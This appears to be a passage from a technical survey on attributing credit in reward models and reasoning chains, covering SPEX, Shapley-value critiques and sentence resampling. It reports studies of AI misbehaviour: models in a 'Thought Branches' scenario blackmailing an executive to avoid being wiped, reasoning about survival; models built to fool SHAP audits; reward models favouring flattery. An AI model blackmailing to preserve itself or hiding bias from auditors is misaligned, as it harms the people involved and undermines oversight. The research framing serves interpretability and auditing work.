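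Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a sentiment classifier for movie reviews and on a three-billion-parameter Llama model answering questions about documents. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and DROP, which requires operations such as counting and sorting. For the Llama model, the value of a coalition was the probability of the original answer after masking. The table gives R² on 10,000 random masks per text.

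| Task | Length | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.48 | −0.23 |

A negative R² means that SHAP's predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are meant to sum to the score of the full text, not to predict the scores of masked versions. Errors in estimating so many credits probably lowered the R² further.

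SPEX was more accurate than the single-credit methods in every group of texts, but it didn't always beat other methods that include interactions. On HotpotQA documents of 16 to 31 sentences, a Banzhaf-based index with groups of up to three reached 0.72, against 0.67 for SPEX. But that index has to list every group, so it is feasible only for short inputs.

The reviews support the assumption that few groups matter. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX needed an average of 114 coefficients, fewer than one per word. However, a random mask removes about half the words, and the result rarely resembles normal text. The R² therefore measures how well SPEX predicts the model's output on badly damaged reviews, while an auditor usually cares about small changes to a complete review.

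People have marked the sentences needed for each answer in HotpotQA, so the methods can also be checked against human labels. Kang and colleagues measured how much of each method's ten most important groups consisted of marked sentences. SPEX did better than Faith-Shap and the Banzhaf-based index at every number of queries tested. In one 128-sentence document, the group of three sentences that SPEX ranked most important was exactly the three marked sentences.

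### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions from fewer scores

Tens of thousands of queries are too many for a large reward model and many responses. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number by about a factor of ten. They noticed that important interactions are usually hierarchical. If a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs inside it tend to have large coefficients too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when one member was removed from a group with one of the largest coefficients, the smaller group was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

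ProxySPEX masks random sets of words, scores the results and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. Each tree predicts a score by checking in sequence whether certain words are present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The algorithm then computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks.

For a document of 128 sentences, ProxySPEX requires between 1,792 and 7,168 queries at the tested settings, compared with 31,488 for SPEX at its standard setting. The overall speedup was smaller than the drop in queries because the trees take time to fit. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX for a small sentiment model and five times as fast for a larger image-text model. It predicted the outputs for masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a sparse linear model without interactions.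 Butler and colleagues used LASSO as the main baseline because SHAP had done so badly in the earlier tests.

The method has trouble when interactions aren't hierarchical. The simplified double negation is an extreme case: the pair has a large coefficient and the single words have none. Splitting on "never" doesn't improve a prediction until the tree also splits on "fails", so an algorithm that adds one split at a time has no basis for choosing the first. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on such functions. Real negations are rarely so symmetrical, but an auditor looking for them should test some directly.

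*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) offers another way to reduce the compute an audit needs, making leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. One shortcut removes whole paragraphs first, then examines individual sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. Another uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. In tests on documents supplied to a language model, removing a paragraph had almost the same effect as the summed effects of removing its sentences one at a time, with a correlation of 0.97.

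Redundancy breaks this relationship. If a paragraph contains only an answer and its repetition, the paragraph test would correctly flag it, but the sentence test would then flag no sentence in it. Using a smaller reward model as a substitute is also risky when auditing for bias, since two reward models can agree on most responses and still differ in how much they reward flattery.

### Scores for text that nobody would write

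All these methods rely on a model's scores for masked text. As the section on SCAR showed, a reward model's scores for fragments can be unreliable, and an auditor may report these errors as facts about the reward model.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dilemma about how to replace missing features. One option is to replace them without regard to the others, as masking does. The model then scores inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the credits depend on how it extrapolates. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that SHAP generates, so the explanations made the models look fair. Even a reward model not built to deceive may score a row of mask symbols as bad writing, and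 then every span gets some credit for not being a mask.

The other option is to fill the gap with text that fits the rest, as resampling does. This keeps the text natural, but a span can then get credit for other text it makes more likely. Suppose a reward model ignores headings and a response contains the heading "Proof". With the heading in place, a language model filling in the missing text is more likely to write a careful argument, which scores well. The heading then gets credit, even though changing it alone would not change the score.

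Whether this indirect credit counts as an error depends on the audit. Kumar and colleagues report that some consider it useful because it can expose a model that uses an innocent-looking feature as a proxy for a forbidden one, while others find it paradoxical to credit a feature the model doesn't use.

They also show that the choice of players can change an audit. Including a feature as a player changes the credit of a third, unrelated feature if the included feature always carries the same information as another, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Merging the answer with its repetition changed the caveat's Shapley credit in the same way.

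Their last mathematical objection is to linearity, which they consider natural for models that add up separate effects but hard to justify for others. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, and their values are 1 and 10, the output is 10. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so the Shapley value gives each feature 5. The output would also be split equally for any other pair of values.

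### Efficient credits and questions about change

An auditor often wants to know how changing a response would affect its score. An example from Kumar and colleagues applies well to length. Let x be a response's length in standard deviations above the average, with lengths normally distributed, and let the score be 2 − (x − 1)². The average score is 0, and a response with x = 1 scores 2. Length is the only feature, so by efficiency its credit is 2. The score peaks at x = 1, so any change in length would lower it, but an auditor might take the positive credit to mean that a longer response would score higher.

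A reward model whose score is 2x also has an average of 0 and a score of 2 at x = 1, so length again gets a credit of 2. With this model, a longer response does score higher, but the auditor can't use the credit to distinguish the two models.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about this kind of ambiguity. It applies to credits that are linear and complete, such as those from SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" is their term for efficiency measured from the model's average output over a baseline distribution. For some questions about how a model behaves near a given input, a user who sees only such credits can do no better than random guessing. In the worst case, a test based on these credits that catches 80% of the models with a certain behavior also wrongly flags at least 80% of those without it.

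The theorem requires the set of possible models to include pairs like the two above, which agree on the credits but behave differently near the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Because SHAP is linear, the problem also arises in models with many features. When a score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, SHAP handles each function separately, so either curve for length could be part of a much larger model and still produce the same credit.

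The main assumptions concern continuous inputs, but deletions from a text can be just as ambiguous. Suppose sentences A and B each score 6 alone but 5 together, because the reward model penalizes repetition. Each gets a Shapley credit of 2.5, yet deleting either one raises the score by 1. If each sentence instead added 2.5 points independently, the credits would be the same, but deleting either one would lower the score by 2.5.

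Efficiency and linearity are therefore less useful to an auditor than they seem. They guarantee that the credits account for the whole score and combine in the same way as the scores, but neither determines the effect of a particular edit. Dropping the axioms isn't enough to solve the problem. The Banzhaf value isn't efficient, yet it still gives 3.5 to the answer in the three-sentence example, even though deleting that sentence doesn't change the score. Leave-one-out gives the correct effect only because it performs the deletion.

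The theorem describes the worst case, so credits may still be informative for some reward models. An auditor with good reason to think that a reward model's score has no interactions between spans could read each Shapley credit as the effect of deleting that span. SPEX's results suggest that language models rarely lack such interactions, since the single-credit methods left much of the variation unexplained.

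Other work finds similar failures with different definitions of importance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It shows that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. This doesn't violate the null player axiom, because a feature can be irrelevant to one prediction and still affect other predictions included in the Shapley average.

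*Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP and LIME also give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model cancel noise in another variable. Suppose the number of citations in a response depends on both its quality and its length, but length is unrelated to quality. A good reward model might count citations and subtract a correction for length. Length would then get nonzero credit, and an auditor could mistake the correction for a bias.

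Retraining also makes credits uncertain. According to Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ranking two features that carry nearly the same information reduces to a coin flip. They recommend averaging SHAP credits over an ensemble of models. For reward models, the average could show whether a bias is likely to come from the training data or only from one training run, but it wouldn't describe the particular model developers plan to use.

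### Asking the reward model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a way around their theorem, which is to state the question precisely and then evaluate the model on inputs chosen to answer it. This can work better than computing a general-purpose credit. Kumar and colleagues likewise recommend methods built for specific uses.

To test for flattery, an auditor could write four versions of each response, with a correct or an incorrect answer and a flattering or a neutral opening of the same length. Suppose the average scores are:

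| | Neutral opening | Flattering opening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 8 | 8 |
| Incorrect answer | 2 | 6 |

Flattery adds nothing to the score of a correct answer and 4 points to that of an incorrect one. The interaction is 8 − 8 − 6 + 2 = −4. This is the same difference of differences as before, but each score now comes from a complete response of a kind the reward model could have seen in training. Matching the lengths of the responses separates the effect of flattery from that of verbosity. Masking spans of the flattering, correct response would not have revealed the problem, because no coalition of its spans contains an incorrect answer.

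Such a test needs few queries. If the effect of flattery on incorrect answers has a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, 100 prompts are enough to estimate its average with a standard error of 0.2. But the auditor has to suspect flattery before testing for it. Credits and interactions are most useful for finding text in a response that nobody thought to test, and the auditor can then check these findings with direct edits.

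Kang and colleagues tested a small Llama model on a modified trolley problem in which the runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The final sentence gives another reason not to pull it, which is that doing so might cause physical strain. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that many words in the final sentence pushed the model towards the wrong answer. When they deleted that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

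## Auditing a model's reasoning by resampling its sentences

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An auditor may want to know which sentences led to the answer, or to a harmful choice. The outcome then replaces the sequence score, and could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Masking works badly here because blanking out a step doesn't change the answer already written.

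In resampling, the auditor cuts the text just before the sentence, then has the model write a different sentence and continue to a new answer. The auditor repeats this many times to get the distribution of answers without the original sentence, and continues many times from just after the original sentence to get the distribution with it. The sentence's credit is the difference between the two distributions. The model writes all the text in the comparison, so nobody has to score a fragment.

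### How Thought Anchors measures a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. No sentence can make a difference on a problem that the model always solves, so they chose ten competition mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each.

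The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each point between sentences. The continuations from just after one sentence also serve as those from just before the next. Even with this reuse, covering every sentence of an average solution takes around 30 million tokens if new continuations are about as long as the text they replace.

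The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, which reveals little about the sentence's effect. To filter these out, Bogdan and colleagues turned each sentence into a vector with an embedding model and kept only replacements whose similarity to the original was below 0.8. That threshold is the median similarity between originals and replacements, so about half of all replacements count as different by construction. An embedding may also miss a small change that matters, such as one digit in a calculation.

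The importance of a sentence is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of final answers after a different sentence and the distribution after the original. If the answer is right 40% of the time with a different sentence and 80% with the original, the divergence is 0.38. It is also 0.38 if the original lowers accuracy from 60% to 20%, so the auditor has to check the accuracies to see whether a sentence helped.

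### Plans and second thoughts

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The chance of a right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, misses this jump because the model hasn't done the conversion by that point.

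Sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt had the highest importance across the solutions. Calculations made up a third of all sentences and mattered most under forced answering, but less under resampling. Once the model has settled on a plan, it usually does the same calculation however it words the next sentence.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model showed a similar pattern on the same ten questions, though that is a small sample. Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with two measures based on the model's attention and found rank correlations of only about 0.2.

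### Credit for a sentence the model would write anyway

If we remove the filter and replace the divergence with a signed difference, this measure becomes the change in expected final score from one prefix to the next, which He and colleagues derived for training. The credits then add up to the outcome minus the chance of success at the start.

The filter breaks this efficiency. Suppose a fraction q of the replacements mean the same as the original and lead to the same results. Then:

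prefix difference = (1 − q) × (chance of success with the original − chance with a different sentence)

If 90% of replacements restate the sentence, and the model succeeds 80% of the time with it and 30% with a different one, the prefix difference is 5 points and the filtered difference is 50. The prefix difference is the one required for training, since it compares the sentence with the policy's average choice. An auditor studying the effect of the sentence's content may prefer the filtered difference, but the filtered credits for ten such sentences would total 500 points, five times the largest possible outcome.

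The estimate is also noisy. Only about 10 of the 100 continuations contain a different sentence, so the 30% figure has a standard error of about 14 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn about this problem.

The filter covers only the replaced sentence. If the model writes something else there but restates the idea later, the outcome changes little and the original sentence gets little credit. An auditor may want this result, because blocking the sentence once wouldn't have changed what the model did. The drawback is that if a model makes the same harmful choice on every path, every sentence gets zero credit. The cause is then in the prompt or the training, which resampling doesn't change.

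The null player axiom holds for the true divergence but not for its estimate. A divergence can't be negative, so chance differences push the estimate above zero even for a sentence with no effect. Linearity holds for signed differences but not for divergences. All these credits depend on the model that generates the continuations, so the same text can get different credits after that model is trained further.

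### Does talk of survival lead to blackmail?

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model works as an email assistant called Alex. The emails reveal that an executive will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail him, after reasoning that includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival," which seem to state the motive.

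The experiment used 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four models, with 100 continuations generated per sentence. A judge model sorted the results into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. By the ordinary measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important.

Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were bringing removed ideas back. They therefore resampled again whenever an idea returned, and defined an idea's resilience as the number of rounds it survived. Their new measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which the idea never comes back. Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds, and their counterfactual++ importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. Two sets of 100 continuations with two equally common outcomes would differ by about 0.01 by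 chance, so these values show no detectable effect. Planning sentences scored higher on this measure.

The method itself partly produces the result for plans. If a plan to blackmail never returns, the model has probably decided on something else, whether or not the original sentence influenced that decision. If talk of survival tends to accompany blackmail, selecting resamples where such talk never returns should exaggerate its effect too, which makes its near-zero importance more convincing.

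That still doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The prompt tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails announce the wipe. Both remain in the context for every continuation, so the sentence about survival may repeat a concern the model already has. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding and note that what a model writes may not match its internal computation.

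### Edits, hints and job applications

Researchers often test reasoning by inserting sentences of their own. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, and compared them with sentences of similar meaning that the model had generated at that point. The handwritten sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while the model's own had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model continued as if the sentence weren't there after 24.5% of handwritten insertions and 11.4% of insertions of its own sentences. An audit based on handwritten edits can therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning.

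Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that the effect of a corrupted step also depends on task difficulty. They altered one step, removed the text after it, and let the model continue. Models tended to ignore the altered step on easy tasks and follow it on hard ones. This difference was smaller in a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning.

Some influences are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues found 40 multiple-choice questions where a hint, such as a professor's opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain of reasoning that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint and resampled the rest. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sharp jump. Ranking sentences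 by importance would miss such a bias, but prefix differences would at least account for it as many small contributions to one total.

A test on job applications generated 500 chains of reasoning for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Calling a candidate overqualified did make refusal more likely. This design can't reliably assign credit to one sentence in one response, but it can show which kinds of reasons tend to make a model reject applicants.

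### A new sentence or a new start

Resampling compares a sentence with other ways of continuing from the same point. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds a comparison with restarting the problem, using the same total computation. Fresh attempts failed to reproduce the value of a point in the reasoning in only 1 of 178 cases. This is consistent with the jump at sentence 13, because a sentence can rescue one solution even if a new attempt would have worked just as well.

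Rewinding can also be used to train a model. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model locate the first error in a failed solution, then rewind to just before it and sample several continuations. They train the model only on the new text, according to how well each continuation did relative to the others. The continuations all share the same opening, so it can't account for the differences between them.

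The method beat GRPO across ten reasoning benchmarks and learned two to three times as fast on a coding test. Its weak point is locating the error. Continuations succeeded nearly twice as often when the opening had no mistake as when it still contained one.

### What the comparison identifies

Zhang's survey of credit assignment gives conditions under which such a comparison measures a definite causal effect. The effect is the expected outcome with the actual sentence or action minus the expected outcome with a reference one. Both options must be possible in the same restored state, and both branches must start from that state and then use the same policy, scoring rule and treatment of randomness. The average difference between the branches is then an unbiased estimate of the effect. Because the effect depends on the reference and the later policy, two studies that choose these differently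 can get different results and both be correct.

For ordinary reasoning text, the state is essentially the text so far, and the basic resampling measure fits these conditions well. Counterfactual++ importance fits less well because it bans an idea from all later text in one branch but not the other, so the branches follow different rules after the sentence.

Agents that browse websites or run programs are harder to audit because a log may omit part of the state. Zhang shows with a small example that even the sign of an action's credit can then be impossible to determine. A hidden variable Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's action always equals Z, the text before it is always the same, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds fit these records:

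| Hidden Z | Action taken | Reward observed | Other action's reward, world 1 | Other action's reward, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, action 1 always earns the reward and action 0 earns it half the time, so the effect of choosing 1 over 0 is +½. In world 2, the effect is −½. Both worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more logs won't show which effect is the real one. An auditor who could restore the hidden state and try the other action would find out immediately.

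Logs can be enough under stronger assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to the reward each action would have produced, and both actions must sometimes occur. The example violates the first assumption because Z determines both the action taken and the reward the other action would have produced.

Many training methods don't include such a comparison. Zhang classifies value functions, process reward models, AI judges and ratios between policies as proxies unless researchers check them against actual continuations or interventions. The log ratios in DPO and PRIME are proxies in this sense, since they match changes in the soft value only if the trained model is optimal. A proxy can still improve training, but an auditor shouldn't report it as the effect of a token.

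### Noise from rewinding, and missing controls

Auditors usually rewind by feeding the earlier text back in as a new prompt. This doesn't restore the model's state exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and that order changes with how the software groups its work.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how feeding text back into a model affects the credit assigned to single tokens at points where the model had two nearly equal options. One run restored the model's stored internal state, another repeated that run exactly, and a third fed the text back in. The main test used school mathematics problems and four continuations per option. Among tokens with nonzero credit in at least one run, feeding the text back in changed whether the credit was positive, zero or negative 33.8% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the exact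 repeat.

Most of these changes were to or from zero. The errors roughly canceled on average, so averages over many sentences, such as those for planning and calculation in *Thought Anchors*, are probably reliable. Lists of the most important tokens are less reliable. When Matteson selected tokens with large credits, 68% of the tokens selected in either the restored or the re-fed run were selected in both, compared with 84% for the exact repeat. Software that fixes the order of the arithmetic removed all the differences. Zhang recommends that researchers state how they restored the model and that they repeat identical branches to measure the noise.

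Zhang's audit of 42 papers on credit assignment shows which other controls are common:

| Control | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that scores whole responses | 40 |
| Test that isolates the credit rule | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No estimate of uncertainty | 21 |

Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, so differences between runs could partly explain many of the reported gains of a few points.

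These counts describe what the papers report and can't be used to rank the methods. The survey's summaries also need checking. For instance, the survey describes SPRO as removing a step and measuring the drop in the chance of success, but SPRO's formula compares token probabilities without removing any steps.

### Counterfactual Shapley credit

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, which an earlier section covered as a training method, Li and colleagues combine rewinding with Shapley's axioms. The players are the actions in one observed attempt. The value of a set of actions is:

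observed outcome − expected outcome if a baseline policy chooses those actions again

Chance events that the new choices don't affect stay fixed, and the policy chooses again after any change of state. By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley credits add up to the observed outcome minus the expected outcome when the baseline chooses every action again.

The skill-and-luck problem of Li and colleagues also shows whether these credits match known causes. In a simplified version, an agent picks one of two branches. On the skill branch, it wins if its second action is right. On the luck branch, a coin toss settles the result immediately and the second action does nothing. If the agent and the baseline both choose at random, the credits are:

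| Attempt | Outcome | Credit for the branch | Credit for the second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, right action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill, wrong action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck, win | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck, loss | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The second action correctly gets zero credit on the luck branch, even after a win. A lucky win gives the branch choice more credit than a skilled win does, but the credit from wins and losses on the luck branch cancels out on average. In the paper's 100-step version, this was the only tested method that gave the first action more credit on successful skill attempts than on luck attempts. It also learned best with random noise added to the rewards. Without the noise, several older methods did as well or better.

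The credits depend on the baseline policy. In another test, an agent collects a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. With a random baseline, most of the agent's 13 steps get almost equal credit. If the baseline can already walk towards the goal, the steps after the door get almost no credit, and the credit goes to collecting the key, unlocking the door and walking in the first room. Shapley's axioms hold in both cases, so an auditor can't use them to choose a baseline.

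Li and colleagues didn't test the method on text, but their definition has a simple consequence there. The state in a chain of reasoning is all the text so far. Once one sentence changes, no later state can match the original, so the model rewrites everything that follows. The value of a set of sentences then depends only on the earliest one in it. If the baseline is the model itself, and it never reproduces a sentence word for word, the Shapley formula reduces to:

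credit of sentence t = dₜ/t + dₜ₊₁/(t + 1) + … + dₙ/n

Here dⱼ is the prefix difference of sentence j, and n is the number of sentences. The formula divides each change in the expected outcome equally among the sentence where it happens and all earlier sentences. If sentence 13 of the binary problem raised the chance of success by 52 percentage points, it would get only 4 of them. Each of the 12 earlier sentences would also get 4, including those that led towards the wrong answer.

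Symmetry causes this, because rewriting any of the 13 sentences would have sent the model down a different path. An auditor looking for the turning point would do better with the undivided prefix difference. In training, the later terms average to zero for a given text up to sentence t, which leaves dₜ/t. The average update would point in the right direction, but the hundredth sentence would get only a hundredth of its prefix difference as credit.
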